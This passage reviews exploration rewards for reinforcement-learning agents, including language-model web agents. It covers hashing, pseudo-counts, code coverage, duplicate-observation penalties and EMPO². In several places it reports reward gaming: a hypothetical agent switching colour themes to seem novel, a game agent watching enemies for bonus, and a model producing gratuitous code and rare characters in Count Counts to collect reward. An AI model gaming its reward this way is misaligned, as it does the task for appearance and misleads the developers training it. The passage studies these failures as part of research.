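One fix is to delete the volatile fields before comparing pages. A developer can write a rule for each field, or find the fields automatically by loading the page twice and discarding whatever differs. In the shop, the second method would correctly remove the advertisement and keep the basket. But it would often miss the clock, because two quick loads usually fall within the same minute, and one missed field is enough to make every page look new again.

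A cruder fix is to ignore the text and compare only the page's structure, the tree of headings, buttons and links that the browser builds. A change in the clock then no longer makes a page new, but neither does a change in the number on the basket, so the third visit counts as a repeat. *Fragment-Based Test Generation For Web Apps* (2021) counts pages that differ only in their data as near-duplicates, which suits a tester who wants to try each function once but is less suitable for an agent if the data determines what it can do next.

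Page structure can also change for trivial reasons. Nica and colleagues considered an existing measure that counts distinct page structures down to a fixed depth, but rejected it partly because switching GitLab's colour theme changes an attribute near the top of every page. Each page the agent has already visited then counts as new. An agent rewarded by this measure would have a reason to keep switching themes.

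A developer can decide what to keep instead of what to remove. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) did this for an agent that answers questions by searching a collection of texts. It reduced each attempt to the set of standardized titles of the paragraphs the agent had retrieved. An attempt earned a bonus of 0.1 if no other attempt in the same training batch had retrieved the same set. Rewording a query therefore earned no bonus unless it brought back different paragraphs.

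Training on the task reward alone expanded the range of questions the agent could solve more than training with the bonus did, so the bonus was not necessary. The comparison is imperfect because a hardware conflict stopped the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000. The untrained model also already tried 40 to 45 different query sequences per problem, which left a novelty bonus little to add.

### Hashing embeddings into buckets

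Writing rules by hand requires knowledge of the site. A more general approach starts with an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Embeddings, like the texts themselves, rarely repeat exactly, so the next step is to group similar ones.

*#Exploration* used a method called SimHash. Let $g(s)$ be the description of state $s$ as a list of $D$ numbers, and let $A$ be a table of random numbers with $k$ rows and $D$ columns, drawn once at the start. Then

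$$\phi(s) = \mathrm{sgn}\big(A\,g(s)\big) \in \{-1, 1\}^k$$

Each row of $A$ defines a random plane through the origin, and each of the $k$ bits records which side of one plane the state is on. States with the same $k$ bits share a bucket, and the bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{n(\phi(s))}$, where $n$ counts visits to the bucket. Each page requires one embedding and one matrix multiplication, regardless of how many pages are stored.

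The number of bits controls how finely the method distinguishes states. If the angle between two embeddings is $\theta$ (in radians), a random plane separates them with probability $\theta/\pi$, so they share a bucket with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)^k$$

If the first two visits to the shop have embeddings 5 degrees apart, they share a bucket 64% of the time with 16 bits, 16% of the time with 64 bits, and less than 0.1% of the time with 256 bits. A developer can pick $k$ so that the second visit usually counts as a repeat. But a new advertisement probably moves the embedding further than a 1 appearing on the basket icon, so a hash coarse enough to merge pages that differ only in the advertisement will usually also merge pages that differ only in the basket.

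In *#Exploration*, Tang and colleagues hashed the screen pixels of video games and varied the number of bits in the hash. In Frostbite, the average score rose from 3,326 with 16 bits to 4,683 with 256, then fell to 1,117 with 512, below the 2,869 of an agent without a bonus. With 512 bits, the hash picked up trivial details of the image, so every state looked new. In another game, Venture, 512 bits gave the best score, so a setting that works in one environment may fail in another.

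They also showed that the choice of what goes into the hash matters. For the game Montezuma's Revenge, they built a hash by hand from facts such as the room number and the agent's position. Adding the enemies' positions lowered the score from 5,661 to 1,672. Each enemy movement then produced a new state, so the agent collected its bonus by watching enemies from a distance and neglected to enter other rooms.

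Replacing the enemy positions with random numbers did less damage, giving a score of 3,112. Presumably random numbers make every place equally new, while moving enemies raise the bonus more in some places than in others. If so, a clock on every page of the shop is less harmful than a rotating advertisement on one page, which would draw the agent back to that page. Such unpredictable content is a worse problem for bonuses based on surprise.

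With language models, hashing has also failed by grouping different outputs together. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried SimHash on solutions to mathematics problems, using the language model's internal representation of each solution as the embedding. Most solutions fell into the same bucket or neighbouring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished them. Dai and colleagues conclude that one fixed list of numbers cannot capture a complicated chain of reasoning, and they abandoned counting for other signals. Embeddings of web pages from the same site may also crowd together, because the pages share menus, footers and vocabulary.

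### Similarity thresholds

Two almost identical pages can fall into different buckets. An agent can avoid this by comparing a new page directly with the stored pages and counting it as new only if its similarity to every stored page is below a threshold. The near-duplicate tool described in *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* computes 64-bit SimHash fingerprints and treats two pages as a match if their fingerprints differ in at most three bits. Pages whose vectors are 5 degrees apart differ in about two bits on average, so they would usually match, although they would rarely fall into the same 64-bit bucket.

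Another common measure is the Jaccard index, the number of items two pages share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Suppose the shop's home page consists of 200 short pieces of text. Changing only the basket number or only the clock leaves 199 in common out of 201, an index of 0.990. If the advertisement takes up five pieces, changing it leaves 195 out of 205, or 0.951. Any threshold strict enough to count a basket change as a new state will therefore also count every change of the clock or advertisement as one. *Fragment-Based Test Generation For Web Apps* similarly concludes from tests on real applications that comparing whole pages using a threshold cannot produce the best map of a site.

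Checking whether a state is new also takes more computation as the agent explores. *Neural Embeddings for Web Testing* (2023) replaced a hand-set similarity threshold with a classifier trained to judge from embeddings whether two pages are near-duplicates or distinct. But its crawler still compares each new page with every state already in its map, so after it has found 10,000 distinct pages, the next step can take up to 10,000 comparisons.

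Nica and colleagues compared descriptions instead of pages. Their exploring agent had GPT-4o write a short account of each page, turned the account into an embedding $f$, and scored novelty as

$$1 - \max_{r} \frac{f \cdot r}{\lVert f \rVert\, \lVert r \rVert}$$

where $r$ runs over the embeddings of states it had already experienced. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. The agent applied the formula to GPT-4o's prediction of where an action would lead, so that it could rank actions before trying them. A written account is unlikely to mention the colour theme or the time, but it may not mention the basket either, and each one costs a call to a large model.

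The agent scored the novelty of actions in a similar way, which caused a different error. In one of three runs with different random seeds, it never managed to create a project, a step that opens up much of GitLab. Its first attempts were incomplete, but the record did not distinguish starting an action from finishing it, so the attempts counted as tried and the agent avoided repeating them.

### Estimating a count by flipping coins

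A pseudo-count estimates how often an agent has visited a state when states never repeat exactly. The first pseudo-counts came from models that predict how probable each state is. If seeing a state once more raises its predicted probability a lot, the agent has probably not seen it often. In *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023) point out that this works only under conditions that are hard to meet. For example, the model must be updated exactly once per visit, which rules out the usual practice of training on batches.

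Their alternative relies on a fact about averages. If a fair coin gives +1 or −1, the square of a single flip is always 1. The average of $n$ flips tends towards zero as $n$ grows, and the expected value of its square is exactly $1/n$. The size of the average can therefore be used to estimate the number of flips without counting them.

To turn this into a visit counter, the program flips $d$ coins on every visit and attaches the results to the state as a label. Suppose $d = 4$ and the agent has visited one state three times, with these labels:

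| | Coin 1 | Coin 2 | Coin 3 | Coin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First visit | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second visit | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Third visit | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Square of average | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1 | 1/9 |

The squares add up to 12/9, and dividing by the number of coins, four, gives 1/3, which is one over the true count of 3. The estimate is usually not exact. With 20 coins, it is typically off by about 30% for a frequently visited state, and more coins make it more precise.

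The program does not store these averages. It trains a neural network $f$ to predict the label from the state, by minimizing the squared error

$$\sum_i \lVert c_i - f(s_i) \rVert^2$$

where $c_i$ is the label from visit $i$. The flips are random, so the network cannot predict them, and the best it can do for a state with several labels is to output their average. The count and the bonus then follow directly:

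$$\frac{1}{d}\lVert f(s) \rVert^2 \approx \frac{1}{N(s)}, \qquad \text{bonus} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\lVert f(s) \rVert^2} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

A network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so visits to one state also reduce the bonus for states like it.

For a state unlike anything in the training data, the network's output tends to be close to zero, as it is for a state with a huge count. Lobel and colleagues therefore add the output of a second network with fixed random weights, scaled so that an unfamiliar state starts with a bonus of about 1. They also train more often on states with low estimated counts, which would otherwise be underrepresented next to common states. In image versions of two small grid games, the method recovered the true counts, but older pseudo-counts could not.

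In the shop, the three home pages all have different text and different labels. A network with unlimited capacity and training time would memorize each label separately, so all three pages would look new, as they do with exact matching. A network that could not tell the pages apart would average the labels and give a count of three, even for the page with the kettle in the basket. The correct answer lies between these two, and no setting selects it directly. This method also requires training another network alongside the agent.

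In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a language model's reasoning, with 20 coins and a second copy of the model to do the counting. They treated every token (a word or part of one) as a state. The highest bonuses went to unusual lines of reasoning, but also to specialized terms and to Python code that the model wrote but could not run. They had to filter out gratuitous code, meaningless repetition and rare characters that the model generated only to earn the bonus.

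With the filters, average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems was 42.2%, compared with 40.5% for plain GRPO. The model had no environment in these tasks, so the result shows that the counter can work with a language model's internal representations, but not that it can recognize a web page.

### Matching interface elements

All of these methods reduce each page to one object and compare the objects. To build maps of phone apps, in which every screen should appear once, *SEE* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the buttons, icons and links that make up each page.

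The program looks only at regions that tend to stay the same, such as the bars at the top and bottom of the screen. For each element there, it records an image embedding and a position. To compare two screens, it scores how much each element on one differs from each element on the other in appearance and position. A standard algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total score. If enough pairs have low scores, the program treats the two screens as the same.

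Fan and colleagues compared this with three methods that use the whole screen and a fixed threshold. Human judges supplied the correct answers, and the figures show how often each method classified a screen correctly.

| What the method compares | 98 screens | 238 screens | 463 screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text on the screen | 90.5% | 83.3% | 58.1% |
| The whole image | 92.3% | 80.4% | 65.2% |
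| All icons | 95.7% | 90.6% | 75.4% |
| Elements in stable regions | 99.3% | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Whole-screen methods that seemed adequate on a small app did poorly on a large one. Fan and colleagues chose the thresholds for the other methods, and better thresholds might have narrowed the gap, but probably not enough to raise 75% to 97%. Errors at this rate add up for a novelty bonus, because the agent can return to a wrongly split screen repeatedly.

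If the shop's clock and advertisement are in the middle of the page, the method doesn't compare them, and the second visit counts as a repeat. The basket icon is probably in the top bar, but it is only one of several elements there, so the third visit is likely to count as a repeat too. The method could also treat two departments with identical bars as the same state.

Nica and colleagues' coverage measure for GitLab also works with elements, but it counts functions instead of pages. Links to two different projects count as one function, "open a project", because their addresses follow the same pattern. A page with forty product links would therefore add no more to the count than a page with one. The measure would also handle the basket well if adding the first item made a checkout button appear, because the button would be a new function. However, it relies on hand-written rules for grouping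 elements, which someone would have to rewrite for each site.

### Counting the code that has run

An agent can detect novelty in software without comparing pages, by tracking which code has run. Every click runs some of the application's code, and a tool can record which lines, branches (the alternatives at each "if") and functions have run so far, which testers call code coverage. An action counts as new if it runs code that has never run before, whatever the page looks like. When the shop's clock ticks or its advertisement changes for the second time, the same code runs again, so neither counts as new. Adding the kettle runs the basket's code for the first time, so the agent earns its reward at that step.

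Testers have used coverage to judge language-model agents. *Understanding Automated Web GUI Testing* (2026) found that one agent, GPTWeb, did not reach high coverage despite its reasoning ability, partly because it often repeated failed or invalid actions. Coverage can also guide an agent without any training. In *WebCraftBench* (2026), when three interactions in a row run no new code, the program extracts the code that has not run, and a second model turns it into written suggestions for the agent.

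Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, used coverage to train an agent called JAMEL. They add up four totals after each step $t$, each of which counts items that have run at least once:

$$\mathcal{C}(t) = \mathrm{lines}(t) + \mathrm{branches}(t) + \mathrm{statements}(t) + \mathrm{functions}(t)$$

The reward is 1 if this total has risen and 0 if it has not:

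$$r_t = \mathbb{1}\big[\mathcal{C}(t) > \mathcal{C}(t-1)\big]$$

A step that runs one new line earns as much as a step that runs a thousand, and an invalid action earns nothing.

Tian and colleagues require a novelty measure to be persistent, meaning that a state must never count as new again after the first visit. Otherwise an agent can earn reward by going in circles. If a rule compared each page with only the last ten, an agent could cycle through eleven pages forever and earn the full bonus at every step. The classical count bonus is not persistent in this strict sense either, because it still rewards repeat visits. With $\beta = 1$, the first hundred visits to a single state earn 18.6 in total.

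Coverage persists because code that has run stays on the list. JAMEL also keeps the list when the browser returns to the application's start page, so repeating the first episode in the same session earns no reward. As the easy discoveries run out, only longer sequences of actions still earn a reward. Tian and colleagues describe this as a natural curriculum, though it also makes rewards rare again.

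### Why the agent needs a memory

A reward that depends on history is hard to learn from when the agent's input is only the current page. Suppose the shop's home page has ten menu links, each of which runs different code. Clicking "Kitchen" earns 1 the first time and 0 the second, although the page looks the same. The agent can't distinguish the two cases, so it can learn only the average reward for that click.

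Rewarding novelty cannot teach an agent to avoid repeating itself if its input doesn't show what it has already done. On a page with ten links, such an agent's chance of choosing any given link is the same on every visit. The best it can do is choose evenly, which opens about 6.5 different links on average in ten visits. If it always chooses the same link, it will open only one, whereas an agent with a record of its clicks can open all ten.

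The anticlockwise rule from the 2018 games avoided this problem only because the maps had no loops. On a website, the simplest memory is to keep the whole history in the prompt, but the text description of a single page can take up thousands of tokens. Many agents therefore drop or summarize older steps, and then have the same problem with anything no longer in the record.

JAMEL compresses the history instead. A 2-billion-parameter model reads each past observation together with the action taken, and its final internal state, a list of 2,048 numbers, becomes the memory of that step. A learned conversion turns each list into the input format of the 7-billion-parameter main model, which reads one such item for each past step, followed by the current page. At step 50, the previous 49 steps take up the space of 49 tokens.

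The memory and the reward both cover all earlier steps in the session, including those from earlier episodes. This match matters for other bonuses too, because an agent normally has no record of its earlier training episodes. Under a lifetime count, it therefore cannot tell from its input whether a page still earns a bonus. It can adapt only slowly, as training changes the model.

### How JAMEL learned to explore, and how well it did

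Tian and colleagues trained JAMEL on selected exploration episodes rather than by reinforcement learning. They first had a general-purpose language model explore 86 web applications with its full history in the prompt, and computed the coverage reward after every step. They then cut each episode after the last step that ran new code, and discarded episodes that ran no new code. If the last new code in a 30-step episode ran at step 22, they kept steps 1 to 22, including any wasted steps.

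This left about 24,000 examples, each containing a page, the memory of earlier steps and the action the first model took. JAMEL learned to imitate those actions. Training updated only the main model and the conversion step, while the small model that compresses the history stayed fixed.

The researchers tested JAMEL on ten applications not seen in training, with 50 steps in each. The score is the average number of steps that ran new code. They compared JAMEL with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a commercial model given its full history in the prompt, and two open agents with 8 billion parameters.

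| Agent | Average score | Input tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with screenshots | 20.9 | 46,521 |
| JAMEL | 20.7 | 2,122 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, text only | 19.9 | 37,878 |
| MAI-UI | 8.4 | 5,960 |
| Mobile-Agent-v3.5 | 5.9 | 5,864 |

JAMEL explored about as well as the commercial model while using about a twentieth as much input. With only ten applications, the differences among the top three are too small to rank them. The two open agents stopped finding new code early, and Tian and colleagues suggest this happened because the agents discard parts of their history.

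That explanation is plausible but untested. The open agents were designed to complete tasks, whereas JAMEL was trained to explore on 86 applications from the same collection as the test applications. Tian and colleagues did not train a copy of JAMEL without the memory, or one that imitated the unfiltered episodes, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from the memory, how much from the coverage signal, and how much from imitating a capable explorer. They also do not show whether JAMEL would be better at completing tasks.

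JAMEL did worst in crowded applications such as the shopping app Pinduoduo, where pop-ups often appear over the page. It kept clicking things behind the pop-up, which were visible but did not respond. These clicks ran no new code, so the signal was correct, but the agent had not learned to close the pop-up first.

### What code coverage misses

The main weakness of code coverage is that an agent can reach new data without running new code. In the shop, a second search for something else will usually run the same lines as the first. The same is true of the second product page and the second item in the basket. An agent looking for the cheapest kettle might have to open fifty product pages, but it would earn a coverage bonus only for the first. In a simulated house whose drawers all share the same code, an agent that had already opened one drawer would earn nothing for opening the one with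 the pencil in it.

Coverage can also reward things that don't matter. Submitting a badly filled-in form may trigger an error message's code for the first time, and under a yes-or-no reward this earns as much as reaching the checkout for the first time. Code that runs on a timer may happen to run for the first time just after an unrelated click, and the click then gets the credit.

JAMEL gets its coverage data from the browser's JavaScript engine, so it does not include code that runs on the website's server. If a site runs most of its code there, very different actions can look the same in the browser.

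Coverage is therefore better for learning what an application can do than for finding what it contains. A search agent needs a measure based on content, such as the set of retrieved titles, and someone again has to decide which differences in content matter.

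## Rewarding unseen observations and penalising repeats

Once a program can recognise a repeat, a developer can train the agent with a penalty for each step that shows it nothing new, or a bonus for each step that shows it something new. Dupty and colleagues penalised repeats in ALFWorld and WebShop, while a method called EMPO² rewards new states in ScienceWorld and WebShop. Both beat plain GRPO by a wide margin, but the evidence that the penalty itself caused the improvement is much stronger than the equivalent evidence for the bonus.

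### The penalty line by line

Dupty and colleagues use a duplicate-observation penalty, a small negative reward for any step whose observation has already appeared in the episode. A program keeps a memory $s$ of the distinct observations so far. At the start of an episode, the memory holds only the opening text. After each action, the program takes the new observation $o$ and does the following:

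1. It checks whether the text of $o$ exactly matches anything in $s$.
2. If it does, the intrinsic reward for the step is $-\gamma$, and the memory stays as it was.
3. If it does not, the intrinsic reward is 0, and the program adds $o$ to the memory.
4. It adds the intrinsic reward to the step's task reward, and the agent trains on the sum.

Here $\gamma$ is the size of the penalty, not the discount factor, which has the same symbol. The researchers set it to one-fortieth of the reward for success after trying a larger and a smaller value. New observations earn no reward, so the agent cannot accumulate reward by collecting them.

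The paper states the rule more generally, as a penalty on any observation that doesn't increase the information in memory. It measures information by the logarithm of the number of distinct observations. Because the logarithm rises exactly when that number does, the rule is equivalent to the check above. For a website with free-form text, a developer could use a different measure, such as embedding similarity, without changing anything else.

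In the failed mug game, 31 of the agent's 50 actions got the reply "Nothing happens." Under this rule, the first of those replies would have carried no penalty, and the other 30 would have carried a total penalty of 30/40, or three-quarters of the reward for success.

Earlier work also penalised repetition. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes training a model on problems it may answer several times. The later the model answered correctly, the smaller its reward, with a further reduction if it had repeated answers. This penalty depends on the model's answers, unlike the duplicate-observation penalty, which depends on what the environment returns.

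Exact matching will miss repeats on a page with a clock, but Dupty and colleagues point out that it never penalizes a new observation. It can still penalize a step that the task requires. Suppose the agent looks in the sink early on, finds it empty, and later returns with a dirty knife to wash. The observation is the same as before, so the step receives a penalty of one-fortieth, even though the agent now has to be at the sink. In WebShop, going back from one product to the results page to open the next receives the same penalty. The penalty is small enough that such steps are still worth taking if they lead to success.

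The penalty also covers the whole episode, but the prompt contains only the most recent observations and actions, so the agent may not know that it is about to repeat an older one.

### Why a fixed failure message helps

In ALFWorld, an action fails when its precondition is not met, for example when the agent tries to cool a mug without standing at the fridge. The reply is always "Nothing happens." The agent's first failure in an episode adds this reply to the memory without a penalty. If the agent then tries to take a pencil from a closed drawer, the attempt is penalised by $\gamma$ because the reply is already in memory, even though the mistake is a different one.

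The penalty therefore discourages failing actions in general, not only repeating the same one. PPO estimates an advantage for each step, so the penalty lowers the advantage of the action that caused it. The model incurs the penalty when it tries to cool the mug away from the fridge, but not when it tries beside the fridge and gets a new reply, so over many episodes it should learn where the action works.

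Dupty and colleagues assume that all failures get the same reply. In a game with specific error messages, such as "the drawer is closed", an agent could make one mistake of each kind without a penalty. They also assume that a failed action changes nothing in the environment, and conclude that avoiding failures loses no information. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because even when the reply is familiar, the agent learns that this particular action does not work here, and the rule does not reward that.

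In these experiments the loss hardly matters, because the prompt lists the actions that will work at each step. Small models still fail surprisingly often, even with this list. The penalty may partly teach models to choose from the list, which is a simpler skill than understanding why a drawer has to be open.

WebShop has no failure message. When the agent clicks something that is not on the page, the site returns the page unchanged, so even the first such click produces a duplicate observation.

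### Why the total penalty measures coverage

Over a whole episode, the penalties add up to a simple quantity. Suppose the agent receives $L$ observations, counting the opening one, and $D$ of them are duplicates. Write $|s_L|$ for the number of distinct observations in memory at the end. Then the total intrinsic reward is

$$R^{\mathrm{int}} = -\gamma D = -\gamma\,(L - |s_L|)$$

The proof only requires counting:

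1. The opening observation cannot be a duplicate, so the memory starts with one entry.
2. Each of the other $L-1$ observations either is a duplicate or adds one entry.
3. Since $D$ of them are duplicates, $L-1-D$ add an entry.
4. The memory therefore ends with $1 + (L-1-D) = L-D$ entries, which gives $D = L - |s_L|$.
5. Each duplicate costs $\gamma$ and nothing else does, so the total is $-\gamma D$.

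A 50-step episode has 51 observations. If 21 are distinct, the penalty for the 30 repeats is 0.75 of the reward for a success. If 41 are distinct, the penalty for the 10 repeats is 0.25 of that reward. Among episodes of the same length, a smaller penalty always means more distinct observations.

The qualifier "of the same length" is needed because an agent can also reduce its penalty by finishing sooner, which leaves less room for duplicates. In ALFWorld this does no harm, since the only way to finish early is to succeed. In WebShop a purchase ends the episode, so an agent could in principle avoid penalties by buying the first item it sees. The task reward discourages this because a poorly matched purchase earns little.

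Dupty and colleagues also relate the penalty to entropy, which measures how evenly an episode's observations are spread. Entropy is highest when every observation is different. They prove that it must lie between two bounds, both of which fall as duplicates increase:

$$\log L - \frac{D+1}{L}\log(D+1) \;\le\; H \;\le\; \log(L-D)$$

For 51 observations, the entropy is between about 1.8 and 3.0 with 30 duplicates, and between about 3.4 and 3.7 with 10. The link is inexact for single steps. A new observation always raises the entropy, but a second look at something the agent has seen only once can also raise it, and the penalty still applies. In the full-length test episodes, though, entropy fell almost perfectly in step as the number of duplicates rose.

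None of this shows that an agent with more distinct observations is closer to finishing its task. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, examined that question with a nearly identical measure. Their score for an attempt of $T$ steps is

$$P = \frac{|s_L| - 1}{T}$$

which is the share of steps that brought a new observation. Since $L = T+1$, this equals $1 - D/T$, so for attempts of equal length it produces the same ranking as the penalty. They use the score only to compare attempts in groups where every attempt failed, because a short success can have lower coverage than a long, wandering failure.

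Yang and colleagues note that coverage is necessary for success but does not measure closeness to it. Every successful attempt requires some minimum number of observations, but an attempt that exceeds this minimum may still end in the wrong place with the wrong object. To test this, they resumed failed attempts from where each had stopped. Those with higher coverage did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Any benefit from the penalty therefore probably comes from making agents look around and waste fewer steps, not from identifying which failures were nearly successes.

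### The same agent with and without the penalty

The best evidence for the penalty is a comparison in which only the penalty changed. Dupty and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO for 100 training steps in ALFWorld, once with the penalty and once without. Both runs used the same settings, prompts, random seed and sequence of training games. The researchers then tested each trained model on 128 episodes in rooms like those from training ("seen") and 128 in new rooms ("unseen").

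| | Seen, no penalty | Seen, with penalty | Unseen, no penalty | Unseen, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 39.1% | 57.8% | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Steps with a repeated observation | 59.3% | 37.0% | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Different places visited per episode | 4.68 | 6.17 | 4.87 | 6.88 |
| Moves that returned to a visited place | 68.6% | 41.3% | 68.7% | 42.3% |
| Episodes in which the agent saw the target object | 76.6% | 87.5% | 64.8% | 85.9% |
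| Failed actions after the first, per episode | 9.87 | 4.65 | 10.12 | 5.09 |

The penalized agent visited more places even though its episodes were shorter (31 steps on average against 38 in seen rooms). Its repeats also fell before its success rose. After 50 training steps, 51.5% of the steps in its training episodes brought a repeated observation, compared with 66.1% for the other agent, yet both succeeded in about 21% of those episodes. By training step 100, the penalized agent was ahead in training success as well, by 49.3% to 41.9%. This order is consistent with better exploration leading to success, but the evidence is weakened somewhat because the penalized agent was already about four points ahead on separate validation games by training step 25.

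An agent cannot succeed without seeing the target object, so the table also shows how often each agent succeeded once it had seen the target. In seen rooms, the rate was 51% for the agent without the penalty and 66% for the penalized agent. In unseen rooms, the rates were 53% and 61%. If the penalized agent had succeeded only as often as the other agent after seeing the target, its overall success rates would have been about 45% in seen rooms and 46% in unseen rooms. Finding the target more often therefore accounts for about 6 of the 19 points gained in seen rooms and 11 of the 18 gained in unseen rooms. This split is approximate because the extra targets it found may have been in harder games.

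The remaining points came after the agent had seen the object. The penalty also applies when agents loop after finding what they need, as in the failed mug game. An agent that avoids these loops has more steps left for washing, heating or putting things away.

### Scores after full training

The main results come from training with the penalty for 300 steps. The success rates for ALFWorld and WebShop are below, along with WebShop's average score, which gives partial credit on a scale of 0 to 100. All the methods trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the figures for the methods without the penalty come from earlier papers.

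| Method | ALFWorld success | WebShop score | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4% | 73.8 | 51.5% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 75.8 | 56.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 83.1 | 65.0% |
| ProxMO | 90.6% | 85.3 | 67.1% |
| PPO with the penalty | 94.0% | 89.2 | 78.3% |

GiGPO is a version of GRPO that also compares steps taken from the same observation in different attempts, which lets it assign credit to individual steps. ProxMO extends the comparison to similar observations.

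*DPEPO* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure than 94.0% for this model. Its method reaches 95.7% in seen rooms and 92.5% in unseen ones, and the paper lists 93.2% for another method, SPEAR. However, the DPEPO agent has other advantages. It controls four copies of the same house at once and succeeds if it reaches the goal in any of them, and it imitates about 500 example trajectories before reinforcement learning.

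DPEPO also discourages repetition, but by changing how much each step counts. A step's reward shrinks by a constant factor for each earlier time the agent took the same action, or took it in the same state. DPEPO then multiplies the attempt's advantage by a number based on this reward. For a step that repeats nothing, the multiplier is two in a successful attempt and zero in a failed one, so training does not discourage new moves merely because the attempt failed. For a highly repetitive step, the multiplier is almost zero in a successful attempt and almost two in a failed one.

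Dupty and colleagues also trained their own GiGPO agent and tested it and the fully trained penalized agent on the same ALFWorld games. The penalized agent succeeded in 95.3% of episodes in seen rooms and 94.5% in unseen ones, compared with 89.1% and 82.8% for GiGPO. In failed episodes in seen rooms, 72% of GiGPO's steps brought repeated observations, compared with 27% for the penalized agent, though the latter figure comes from only about six episodes. In those episodes, the penalized agent mostly kept finding new things until it ran out of steps, rather than looping, which is the kind of failure to expect from Yang and colleagues' warning about coverage.

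This comparison gives less support to the claim that the penalty teaches preconditions. In seen rooms, the environment allowed 97.4% of the penalized agent's actions and 98.0% of GiGPO's. The agents differed more clearly in how often they repeated failures. About half of GiGPO's failed actions were exact repeats of one that had already failed in the episode, compared with a quarter of the penalized agent's. In the shorter comparison, the penalty had raised the share of allowed actions from 68% to 82%. The penalty seems to speed up learning which actions work, but a good training method also teaches this without it.

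The WebShop gain is harder to explain. The penalized agent's success rate was 13 points above GiGPO's published figure, but it repeated an action or an observation in 40.8% of its steps, only slightly less than the 43.3% for the GiGPO agent trained for comparison. In ALFWorld, repetition fell from 45.3% to 11.5%. Some repetition is useful in WebShop because comparing products means going back to the results, so there may have been less unnecessary repetition to remove. But then it is unclear how the penalty could have produced most of the gain, and the researchers do not report a WebShop run with only the penalty switched off.

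### How EMPO² pays for new states

EMPO² (exploratory memory-augmented on- and off-policy optimization) combines a novelty bonus with notes that the agent writes to itself. Liu, Kim and colleagues built it on GRPO and used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (*Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*, 2026).

For the bonus, a program stores a list of distinct states. It compares each new state with the list by cosine similarity. If the similarity falls below a threshold, the state joins the list and earns a reward. The formula for the reward is

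$$r^{\mathrm{intrinsic}} = \frac{1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of similar past states.

The description and the formula are not quite consistent. If only states unlike anything on the list receive a reward, then $n$ is zero for each of them and the formula is undefined. Counting the new state itself makes $n$ equal to 1, but then the reward is always 1 and the formula is unnecessary. The formula does make sense if every visit receives a reward and $n$ counts the visits so far, including the current one, as in the classical count bonus. The paper's pseudocode omits the bonus, so it does not show which reading is correct. The paper also does not specify whether the list lasts for one episode or for all of training. Anyone reproducing the bonus would have to choose, and the choice changes how much reward an agent gets for repeating a loop.

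### Tips and mixed updates

The rest of EMPO² addresses a weakness of training on rewards alone, where an agent starts each episode with no record of what went wrong in the last one. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a ScienceWorld task in which the agent has to focus on a red light bulb, then build a circuit to light it. The agent starts in a hallway with no bulb, but it follows the instructions literally, tries to focus on the bulb at once, and fails with a score of −100. Under plain GRPO it keeps making this mistake, because each attempt gives it only a numerical reward.

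In EMPO², the agent ends each episode by writing a one-sentence tip about what happened, what it learned and how far it was from finishing. The program stores the tip with the episode's score. In later episodes, it looks up tips from similar situations and adds up to ten of them to the prompt, best scores first. One tip reads "Focus on red light bulb but cannot find it in the hallway." With this tip in its prompt, the agent went to the workshop instead.

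The agent has to manage without tips once training is over, so the method also trains it to act as if it had read them. There are three kinds of training round:

- In about three-quarters of rounds, the agent acts without tips and learns from the result in the normal way.
- In about 8%, it acts with tips, and the update keeps them in the prompt. This trains the agent to use tips well.
- In about 17%, it acts with tips, but the update removes them. Training then makes the successful actions more likely given the task and the observation alone.

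In the last kind of round, if going to the workshop led to a good score, the model becomes more likely to go there from the hallway without a tip. The researchers call this a form of distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce what a better-informed version of itself did.

Removing the tips can make training unstable, and in some runs training broke down completely. Without the tip, the model may give some words of the action a very low probability, and learning from such words produces extreme updates. EMPO² therefore ignores any word whose probability without the tip is below a threshold. This stabilizes training, but it presumably also discards some of the most useful training signal, since the tip made the most difference to words the model would almost never write by itself.

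The tips also give the agent part of the record it would need to tell which states still earn a lifetime bonus, but only a quarter of the rounds use tips.

### What the EMPO² results show about the bonus

Liu and colleagues tested the agents without tips, on versions of the tasks that they had not seen in training. On 18 ScienceWorld tasks, scored from −100 to 100, the untrained model averaged −61.3, GRPO averaged 33.2 and EMPO² averaged 75.9. EMPO² scored 100 on seven tasks. On the task of powering a component such as the light bulb, it scored 94.3, while GRPO scored 15.1. GRPO did slightly better than EMPO² on one of the three chemistry tasks.

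In WebShop, EMPO² had an average score of 88.3 and a success rate of 76.9%. GRPO had 79.3 and 66.1%, and the better of two versions of GiGPO had 86.2 and 75.2%. EMPO²'s lead over GiGPO is well within the variation between runs. Dupty and colleagues' agent did about as well (89.2 and 78.3%) with a much smaller model and no tips, although the two studies trained under different conditions.

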